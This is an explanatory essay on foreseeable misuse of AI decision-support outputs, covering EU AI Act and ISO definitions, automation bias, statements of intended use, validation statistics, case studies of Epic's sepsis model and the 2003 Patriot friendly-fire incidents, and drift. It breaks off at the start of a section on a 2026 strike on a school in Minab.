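# Foreseeable misuse of AI decision-support outputs, and how to control it

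## What decision-support outputs are, and what counts as foreseeable misuse

A decision-support system is software that processes data to help people make decisions. Its output can be a score, an alert, a ranking, a summary or a recommendation. The person who receives it should weigh it with everything else they know before acting. Banks use these systems to spot fraud, hospitals to identify patients who need attention, and armies to sort through surveillance data.

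Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees to which developers gradually added knowledge of the field. Developers now more often train a model on large amounts of past data, and the model captures patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. The products vary in scope. Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of the military systems that Wood and colleagues describe, combines data from satellites, radar and social media, and the company claims that it can notify users when the data meet conditions they have set. Clearview AI sells a much narrower system that recognises faces.

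Suppose a bank screens card payments for fraud (the figures here are invented). The model's input is the amount, the shop, the time, the country and the customer's past purchases, and its output is a score between 0 and 100. The software raises an alert for any score above 80. A payment of €900 at an electronics shop abroad, at three in the morning, scores 87. An analyst opens the alert and phones the customer, who is on holiday and has just replaced a lost laptop. The analyst decides that the payment is genuine and releases it. The score meant only that the payment resembled past fraud, and the analyst made the decision using a fact that was not in the model's input.

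### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Much of the vocabulary for describing misuse comes from product safety. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, bases a device's intended use on the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and information. Clause 3.15 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the manufacturer" which "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This covers both intentional and unintentional acts. A 2025 guide from the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, sets out both definitions and notes that many readers wrongly take "misuse" to imply bad intentions.

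The idea of foreseeable misuse is much older than AI law. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, has a 2013 entry for *reasonably foreseeable misuse* that takes almost the same wording from a 1999 ISO/IEC guide. ISO added the definition to the 2019 edition of its device standard (Brennan, 2019, *Newly Revised ISO Standard Will Help Device Manufacturers Address Risk Management*).

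The European Union's AI Act applies the idea to AI systems. Point 12 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. Promotional and sales materials help establish the intended purpose, as do the instructions and technical documentation. If a vendor's manual limits a fraud score to card payments but its sales staff pitch it for loan applications, the vendor has arguably made loans part of the intended purpose.

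Point 13 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but that one could reasonably expect from human behaviour or from the system's "interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. The ISO definition mentions only human behaviour. The reference to other systems matters for decision support because another program may read a score before any person does and act on it.

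None of these definitions specifies how likely a behaviour must be to count as foreseeable. The European Commission's *Recital 65* page, which gives the part of the Act's preamble on risk management for high-risk systems, ties the judgement to the characteristics and use of the particular system, so a provider cannot rely on a generic list. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, offers a working rule that once an action has occurred, the manufacturer has to treat it as foreseeable. This is its own reading and not part of the definition, but it means that manufacturers can use complaints and incident reports to identify foreseeable misuse. The institute's guide treats a patient sharing single-use lancets with relatives, against the instructions, as foreseeable, but not a surgeon using a disposable scalpel made for general surgery in experimental micro-neurosurgery. It also warns manufacturers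 against confusing what they failed to anticipate with what nobody could have anticipated.

### Model errors, abnormal use and malicious use

The score of 87 for an honest payment was a model error. There was no misuse, because the analyst checked the alert as the provider intended and rejected it. If she had blocked the card on the score alone because forty more alerts were waiting, the model error would have been the same, but her misuse of the score would have left the customer stranded. Misuse can also do harm when the model is accurate. For example, a lender might use an accurate card fraud score to decide on a mortgage application, although the score is weak evidence of whether the applicant will repay.

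Users also make honest mistakes. IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), the usability standard for medical devices, treats these "use errors" as part of normal use. The Johner Institute gives the example of someone who types a laboratory value in the wrong unit, through inattention or because they did not know there were two units.

The usability standard has a separate category, abnormal use, for deliberate acts or omissions that violate normal use and whose risk the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control through the user interface. The guide's example is a hospital technician who disables a respirator's safety alarms because they keep going off. According to Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating*, the US Food and Drug Administration uses the term more narrowly, only for abuse and sabotage.

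A manufacturer may identify abnormal use under the usability standard, but the process in that standard does not assess or reduce its risks. A provider of decision support might therefore want to class an analyst who approves alerts without reading them as an abnormal user and take no further action. But foreseeable abnormal use still falls under ISO 14971, which, according to the Johner Institute, covers the "bad user" as well as the good one. It is also hard to maintain that the behaviour is beyond the interface's control, because an interface can make unread approvals harder, for instance by keeping the approve button inactive until the analyst has opened the file.

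Malicious use differs in its aim. A thief who splits a purchase into small payments to stay under the alert threshold is attacking the system, and so is an employee who suppresses alerts on a friend's card. Some attacks are foreseeable, and the ISO definition does not exclude them. But they call for different measures, because a security team has to plan for an adversary who adapts to each defence, whereas the hurried analyst does not want fraud to succeed. People can also deliberately depart from the instructions with good intentions. Doctors sometimes use a device on patients outside its intended group because they judge that withholding it would be riskier, and the Johner Institute counts this off-label use as foreseeable misuse.

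### Overreliance and its opposite

Psychologists and engineers who study automation use the word "misuse" more narrowly. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is when an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it will affect people's performance, and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain.

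*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each failure on the operator's side. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the event is. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the model flags 90 of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. Analysts then receive 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Although the model catches 90% of the fraud, analysts see about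 eleven false alarms for each real case every day, which gives them a reason to stop looking closely.

Overreliance on a system is now usually called automation bias. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, or to let it do too much of one's thinking, even when there is contradictory evidence. A person may act on a wrong output, as when the analyst blocks an honest customer's card because the score was high. Or a person may miss what the system did not flag, as when a fraud scores 60, no alert appears, and nobody reads the details that would have raised suspicion. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew failed in this second way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

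### Six patterns

Parasuraman and Riley's misuse covers only part of what the AI Act's definition takes in, since a bank can repurpose a score without anyone trusting it too much. For decision-support outputs, the foreseeable misuses fall into six patterns:

- People use the system outside its tested conditions, in a setting, on a population or at a workload for which nobody has measured its performance.
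- They rely on an outdated model or unsuitable data, because the world has changed since the developers built the model or because the records they feed it are old, incomplete or of the wrong kind.
- They transfer the output to a new purpose, such as a fraud score that a lender reads as a sign of creditworthiness.
- They follow recommendations as commands, and the advice settles a decision that it was supposed to inform.
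- They skip the human review, or keep it in name while the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to reject anything.
- They pass the output on to other people or software without the warnings and context that came with it.

A single case often involves several of these misuses. If the bank's loan software reads the fraud score and refuses applicants automatically, the bank has used the score for a new purpose, passed it to another system and removed human review.

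### Who misuses the output

The operator is the easiest person to identify because her name is on the decision, but a manager may have given her ninety seconds for each alert or scored her on how many she closes. This fits Parasuraman and Riley's category of abuse, and they add that abuse by designers and managers can promote misuse and disuse among operators. Kahn similarly argues that merely placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that organisations have to shape the conditions of use through testing, policy and training. Her essay is about armed forces, which she thinks have unusual control over their users. A bank or hospital will have less control over its staff, though it does set their targets and deadlines.

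One employee's use of an AI system can change the whole organisation's legal position. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, a lawyer gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's terms forbid using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but an employee starts screening CVs with it anyway. The company would then have changed the system's purpose, perhaps without its management knowing, and could take on a provider's legal duties.

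In other cases no operator is present. If a program blocks every card with a score above 80, each alert becomes a final decision, and this happens thousands of times without anyone considering an individual case. Any carelessness lies with the people who connected the scoring system to the blocking program and chose the threshold. They may work for the provider, the deployer or a contractor in between.

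### Whether "misuse" blames the wrong people

One objection to the vocabulary of "misuse" is that it blames users for bad design. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, makes the best-known version of this argument. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She observes that "human error" generally means the operator's error rather than the designer's, and "misuse" can easily be used the same way.

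Elish's main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error, even though the plant's design had given the operators wrong information. Elish sees the same pattern of blame in the death of a pedestrian whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misclassified the woman, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car, were off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief still suggested early on that Uber was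 probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish does not claim that operators always get the blame. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. She suggests this was because the facts emerged slowly, which left time for inquiries, and because the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. Her evidence is a few accidents she chose and the press coverage of them, which was mostly American, and she sets aside legal liability. This evidence shows that blame can shift towards the operator, but not how often it does.

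If a provider could have predicted that analysts would approve alerts without reading them, that misuse is foreseeable. It is a risk of the product, and the provider had to address it before anyone was harmed. Under Recital 65 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system should identify foreseeable misuses, take measures against the risks, and describe in the instructions the circumstances that may lead to harm, so that the deployer can take them into account. On this reading, a finding of misuse is a reason to examine the provider's risk analysis as well as the operator's conduct.

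A provider can try to meet its duty on foreseeable misuse with a paragraph in the manual. Elish quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015 that Tesla's Autosteer was almost at the point where drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but that they had to keep them on. A warning like that identifies the foreseeable misuse but leaves the driver responsible for it. The EU AI Act leaves less room for this than a duty only to warn would, because Recital 65 expects providers to take measures against the risk as well as describe it, and because sales statements count towards the intended purpose. The recital encourages providers to consider additional training of the system against foreseeable misuse, but does not require it.

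## Stating the intended use and keeping within tested conditions

A statement of intended use is worth writing only if someone who reads the logs afterwards could tell when the product had been used outside it. Suppose a vendor describes its product as a tool for helping clinicians identify sepsis early. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.) That description rules out hardly any use. A nurse could apply the score to a child, a manager could use it to allocate beds, and an ordering system could start antibiotics whenever the score was high, all without contradicting the description.

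### Writing a statement of use

The statement of intended use should name the decision that the output informs, the people who may use it, the population and setting, the model version, the inputs the model accepts and how old they can be, and the actions that the output may not trigger on its own. The table below gives an example for a sepsis alert in an imaginary hospital's emergency department. The values are invented, and a real hospital would take them from its own tests and clinical staff.

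| Item | Statement of use | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Decision informed | Whether a nurse or doctor should examine the patient for sepsis within 30 minutes | A manager ranks patients for intensive care beds by their scores |
| Permitted users | Emergency nurses and doctors who have completed the hospital's training on the alert | A temporary doctor without the training acts on alerts |
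| Population | Adults aged 18 or over, except obstetric patients | A score appears for a 15-year-old |
| Setting | The emergency department, until the patient moves to a ward | Ward staff go on using the score after the transfer |
| Accepted inputs | Temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and a full blood count | The software produces a score without a blood count |
| Maximum age of inputs | One hour for vital signs, 12 hours for the blood count | The score at noon uses a pulse reading from 8 a.m. |
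| Model version and threshold | Version 2, trained on this hospital's own records, with an alert at 25 or above | The vendor installs an update and nobody repeats the tests |
| Actions it may not trigger alone | Ordering antibiotics, moving or discharging a patient, or cancelling other checks because the score is low | The ordering system prescribes antibiotics at a score of 60 |

Software can enforce some of these rows, for example by refusing a pulse reading that is four hours old or hiding the score once the patient reaches a ward. It cannot detect why a manager has opened a list of scores, so the hospital would have to find that breach by checking access logs or asking. The last row covers low scores as well as high ones, because a doctor who skips an examination when no alert appears has also let the system's output determine the decision.

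A narrow statement of intended use will exclude some patients who would benefit from the alert. Staff who believe a patient would benefit will use the score anyway, much as doctors use medical devices off-label. The hospital can let a senior clinician authorise such exceptions and record the reasons, then use these records to decide which groups to include in its next test.

### Scope questions and general-purpose chatbots

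In its guidance on decision support for military commanders, CSET asks whether the system's scope is well defined and whether users understand it, then lists common sources of trouble. An AI system is prone to fail in a setting that differs meaningfully from its training data. Predictions based on physical laws deserve more trust than predictions about how people will interact, which lack accurate models and direct observations to draw on. Some uncertainty remains no matter how good the system is, so no software can predict with certainty what an enemy will do.

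The table stops at the ward door because of the question about settings. The question about prediction is harder to answer for sepsis than it first appears. Sepsis is a bodily process, but hospital records also reflect what doctors suspected and when they acted, so a model trained on those records partly predicts doctors' suspicions and actions. To address the question about uncertainty, the hospital should tell its staff that a low score does not rule out sepsis.

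CSET also warns that flexible systems can confuse operators and lead to misuse if they lack well-defined use cases or guardrails. General-purpose chatbots are the extreme case, because most rows of the table would have to stay blank. Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's notes into one and asks whether sepsis is likely. Her question defines the decision, the population is anyone whose notes she might paste, and nothing limits how old the test results in those notes can be. The provider may replace the model without changing the product's name. The answer comes as prose, with no set threshold for raising an alert, and rewording the question might change the answer.

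The provider can forbid particular uses in its terms, but every other use remains in scope, and no test can cover them all. Users also get little warning when they go outside the tested conditions. CSET notes that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

A hospital that deploys a general-purpose chatbot can still write a statement of use for a single task. It could give staff a form with set fields, send the chatbot one fixed question, keep to one model version and test that arrangement on past cases. With those restrictions, the tool would no longer be general-purpose. Staff who found it too restrictive could open the ordinary chatbot in another window, and the hospital would have to block that or at least check for it.

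### What a test supports

Suppose the hospital tries its alert on 300 patients who had sepsis, and the alert misses none of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 cases is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

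Taking natural logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1% (the exact answer is 0.99%). Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hospital would need 3,000 cases without a miss. One miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

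The calculation holds only for conditions like those the hospital sampled. If 30 of the 300 patients arrived at night, the bound for night-time is about 3/30, or 10%. If none did, the test gives no bound for night-time, when fewer staff are on duty and blood results may take longer, and adding more daytime patients would not provide one.

The independence of the scores also matters, because a sepsis model may score each patient every 15 minutes. At one of the hospitals discussed below, the median patient received 93 scores, so 300 scores could come from three or four people.

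A very large test can still contain almost no information about a particular group. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model on 198,494 hospital visits. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The sample included 1,397 obstetric admissions, but only one counted as sepsis under the definition used to train the model. The AUC for that group was 0.80. Under another standard definition, there was also one case, but the AUC was 0.04.

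Both figures have narrow 95% confidence intervals, 0.78 to 0.81 and 0.03 to 0.05. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling their own data, but resampling one septic patient many times cannot show how the model would perform on a different one. A hospital that saw only the 0.80 might conclude that the alert worked in obstetrics. This is why the imaginary hospital leaves obstetric patients out.

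A system's overall accuracy can likewise hide the conditions in which it performs badly. The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite, drone and radar data and classifies possible targets. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

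The 60% accuracy figure therefore depends on how much bad weather the test included. If a fifth of the test images came from adverse conditions and accuracy on those was 30%, accuracy on the rest must have been 67.5%. A unit that met adverse conditions three-fifths of the time would then get 45% overall from the same software. A commander needs separate figures for adverse and other conditions. The figures given here date from 2024 or earlier, so they are no guide to the version in use today.

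### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to a large share of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), using the past records of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these patients' 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

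The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The alert contributed less than its sensitivity implies, because doctors had already begun treating many of the patients it caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

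Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that Epic disputed the study. Singh's point seems right for a hospital that wants an early warning, since a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects sepsis and a score that rises at that point is too late to warn her.

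Later research on the same version supported this. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions from before treatment. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, which helps explain the fall. It was also less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

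All of this concerns version 1. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of model (many small decision trees that correct one another's errors). Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Three evaluations from 2026 better reflect the current product. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that were using a locally tuned version 2. Dutta and colleagues trained it on their own hospitals' data and recorded its scores without showing them to staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also kept the scores hidden but used the standard model without local tuning.

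| Evaluation | Version and setting | AUC per stay | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Version 1, one health system, past records | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, tuned locally, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, trained locally, nine hospitals | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
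| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, standard model, three hospitals | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows use different thresholds and definitions of sepsis, so they allow only a rough comparison. The four-system study is a fairer comparison because it tested both versions on the same patients. In that study, version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site. The 2021 result therefore no longer fairly describes what Epic sells, but it still matters to many hospitals. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using the original.

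False alarms are still common. In the four-system study, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. As with the bank's fraud alerts, most are false because the event is rare.

Tuttle and colleagues found that the method of counting also changes the result. The usual method takes one score per hospital stay. For patients who develop sepsis, it is the highest score in a period shortly before onset (eight hours in this study), and for everyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. To imitate what a doctor on duty sees, the researchers then took the highest score from the previous two hours, for every hour, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

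Dutta and colleagues got a much better figure for individual predictions, 0.84 over eight hours. Local training may account for some of the difference, but the two studies also calculated the figure differently. A hospital that reads "AUC 0.86" in a brochure should ask which method produced it.

None of these studies measured whether the alert saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study that linked an Epic-based alert to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. They consider that study highly prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have found more mild cases.

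### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects incoming objects, classifies them and fires missiles at those it classes as threats. In 2003 it classified objects by programmed criteria rather than with a trained model, but its crews, like other users of decision support, had to judge whether to believe its labels. Its main task during the invasion of Iraq that year was to stop ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the missiles caused damage.

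In the same campaign, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* identifies the aircraft as one British and one American fighter. The software had classified one as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile.

On 22 March, a battery shot down the Royal Air Force Tornado as it came in to land at Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British inquiry, the error arose because the Tornado's flight path met the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles when the aircraft began its descent. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and should have reflected the threat known to exist in Iraq.

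Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's IFF did not work. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure and that the equipment had appeared normal to the crew.

American and British investigators emphasised different causes. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the IFF failure led to the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the wide criteria and weak rules of engagement as well as the IFF. The British account is more convincing because a silent IFF explains why the battery did not recognise a friendly aircraft, but not why the software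 labelled a landing aircraft as a missile. The rules could also have been inadequate even if the crew followed them correctly.

The Patriot shootings involved two different failures of testing. In one, tests exposed a problem but the military did not act on the results. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

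The other failure was that Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, in which most objects on the radar are hostile, rather than the conditions in Iraq. There, the nine ballistic missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not list the conditions the Army had tested. However, only one flight simulator was available for Patriot's initial operational test, so testers could examine only one battery at a time, whereas about 60 American and allied fire units went to the war.

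To show with 95% confidence that Patriot would wrongly engage no more than one friendly flight in 41,000, testers would have needed about 123,000 representative flights without an error, according to the rule of three. No exercise could provide that many, so the Defense Science Board recommended measures that do not depend on the classifier being right, such as safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

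The crews had several reasons to trust the label. The Army had trained them to trust the software, and the operating procedure was largely automatic, which makes sense when many missiles are arriving at once and there is little time to think. A crew member who doubted the classification also had few ways to check it. The Defense Science Board found that data links between air-defence systems were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone". The British Ministry of Defence lists the battery's autonomous operation among the contributory factors, along with firing doctrine and crew training.

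A statement of use for Patriot in Iraq could have limited the self-defence function to missile types Iraq was known to have, and could have required a further check near friendly air bases. CSET similarly advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which a unit may use decision support, and to prepare their forces to change the software's settings as conditions change.

### Local validation and silent trials

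Local validation means testing the system on the deployer's own cases before relying on it. The strongest recent evidence for it is the four-system study of Epic's version 2. Two of the health systems used the same software, each tuned to its own records, but one needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases and the other needed 37. If the first had copied the second's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without internal validation.

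A hospital should also validate the model separately for each setting in its statement of use. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They think the model had more difficulty distinguishing between patients in intensive care because nearly everyone there is at high risk. These figures would justify a statement that covers emergency patients and leaves out intensive care until someone finds a better model or threshold.

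The result of a local validation depends on how the hospital defines a correct answer. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94. A hospital could choose the definition with the highest AUC without falsifying anything. The definition in the four-system study required both a culture and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, for whom an alert would matter most. Even a careful validation describes only the months it covered, and later changes in patients or practice can make it obsolete.

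In a silent trial, the system runs on live data and stores its outputs without showing them to staff. This tests the real data feeds, with their delays and gaps, which a test on tidied historical records may not do. It also keeps the alert from influencing the outcome later used to judge it. The four-system study lacked this protection because staff were already receiving version 2's alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders then help classify the patient as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They could not run both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

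A silent trial also lets the deployer test settings safely. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for individual predictions dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. They suggest that an early false alert can suppress a later, correct one for the same patient. A hospital that introduced muting without such a trial might not notice the loss of accuracy, because its staff would see only that there were fewer alerts.

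Clinicians don't see the alerts in a silent trial, so it cannot measure overreliance, alarm fatigue or hurried review. Dutta and colleagues caution that good statistical performance in a silent trial does not necessarily bring clinical benefit. The hospital still needs a supervised period afterward in which a small group of staff see the alerts and someone records how they respond.

### Input checks, refusal and unfamiliar cases

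Once the system is in use, software can check each case against the statement of use. The simplest control is an input-range check, which rejects a body temperature of 370 degrees or a patient aged 15. It catches typing errors, wrong units and excluded groups. It misses wrong but plausible values, such as another patient's pulse, and unusual combinations of values that are each normal. The check is also less effective when its limits are too wide. The Tornado's descent fell within Patriot's range for an anti-radiation missile because that range was so wide.

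Missing values need a separate rule. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the software treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as meaning that the patient was breathing room air. That is usually a sensible assumption, because nurses tend to record oxygen only when they give it. But if a nurse has given oxygen and not yet recorded it, the data will make the patient appear healthier than they are. A range check would not catch this error, because room air is a normal value.

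The system can instead withhold an output when an essential input is missing. Epic advises users of version 2 to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because such scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice in their analysis. Depending on the health system, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count, and so had no usable score beforehand. Disregarding these scores avoided unreliable predictions, but it also left out patients who were already very ill when they arrived.

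If the screen shows no alert when the tool has not produced a score, a busy nurse may take that as a sign of low risk. If it instead shows a message that no score is available because the blood count is missing, she knows to rely on her own examination, and someone may be prompted to draw the blood. The deployer should also count missing scores by site and hour, because a hospital with slow laboratory results at night could find that its alert works mainly during the day.

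The remaining control is meant to detect inputs unlike those the developers used to train or test the model. One common method measures how far a new case lies from the nearest training cases and withholds the output or attaches a warning when the distance is too great. This could catch unusual combinations of values that pass the range checks. However, a threshold strict enough to keep out strange cases will also reject many ordinary patients.

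Software often reports the model's own confidence, but a deployer should check that figure against results before using it to decide when the system refuses. Military Times reports that Daniel Simpson, then a major general in the US Air Force's intelligence staff, said in 2021 that an experimental Air Force targeting system was about 25% accurate in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. He blamed the training data and called the system "confidently wrong". This is one official's account of one experimental tool, so it does not establish how common the problem is.

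Even a good detector only compares the data it receives with its reference data, so it cannot detect that a blood count is a week old if nobody has attached a date to it.

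## Outdated models, stale records and unsuitable data

A sepsis score looks the same on the screen whether the blood count behind it is an hour old or a week old. It also looks the same if the model has become less accurate since the hospital tested it, or if someone has given the model a kind of data it cannot handle. These problems need different remedies, since retraining a model does not update a stale record.

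### Telling the faults apart

The bank's fraud model from the first section could suffer from any of these faults:

| Fault | Example at the bank | Where the errors appear | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged model | Thieves have switched to a kind of purchase that was rare in the training data | Across recent cases, usually growing over weeks or months | Retrain or replace the model |
| Old record | The model reads a customer's former address, so shops near her new home count as distant | Among customers whose records are out of date | Correct the record |
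| Unsuitable input | Staff run bank transfers through the card model and put the recipient's name in the field for the shop | Among inputs of that kind, from the first day | Reject the input or use another model |

A technician can often find the fault by taking a batch of wrong outputs, replacing the old entries with current ones and running the same model again. She needs a batch because even a good model gets some cases wrong. If most of the outputs are now right, the records were at fault. If they are still wrong although every entry is current and of the right kind, the model is probably at fault. Updating the entries will not help with the bank transfers, because a transfer has no shop to record.

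Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world, the data or the users change after developers build or test a model. It can be hard to detect from the alerts alone. The bank's model originally caught 90 of the 100 frauds each day and flagged 1% of honest payments, which gave analysts 1,089 alerts. If thieves change their methods and the model catches only 60 frauds, analysts receive 1,059 alerts. That 3% drop is too small to notice, but the number of missed frauds rises from 10 a day to 40, and the bank finds out weeks later, when customers dispute the payments. If instead the model still catches 90 frauds but flags 2% of honest payments because customers are travelling more, the alerts nearly double to 2,088 and analysts will notice the same day.

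The bank therefore has to compare the model's scores with confirmed outcomes. A small sample is enough to detect a large loss of accuracy. A model with a 90% catch rate should flag about 27 of 30 confirmed frauds, give or take two, so a count of 18 would be a clear sign of drift. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take several hundred confirmed frauds.

Users can also cause drift. If nurses begin to record oxygen only for patients the alert has already flagged, a blank entry no longer means what it meant in the training data, even though neither the patients nor the software has changed.

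### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

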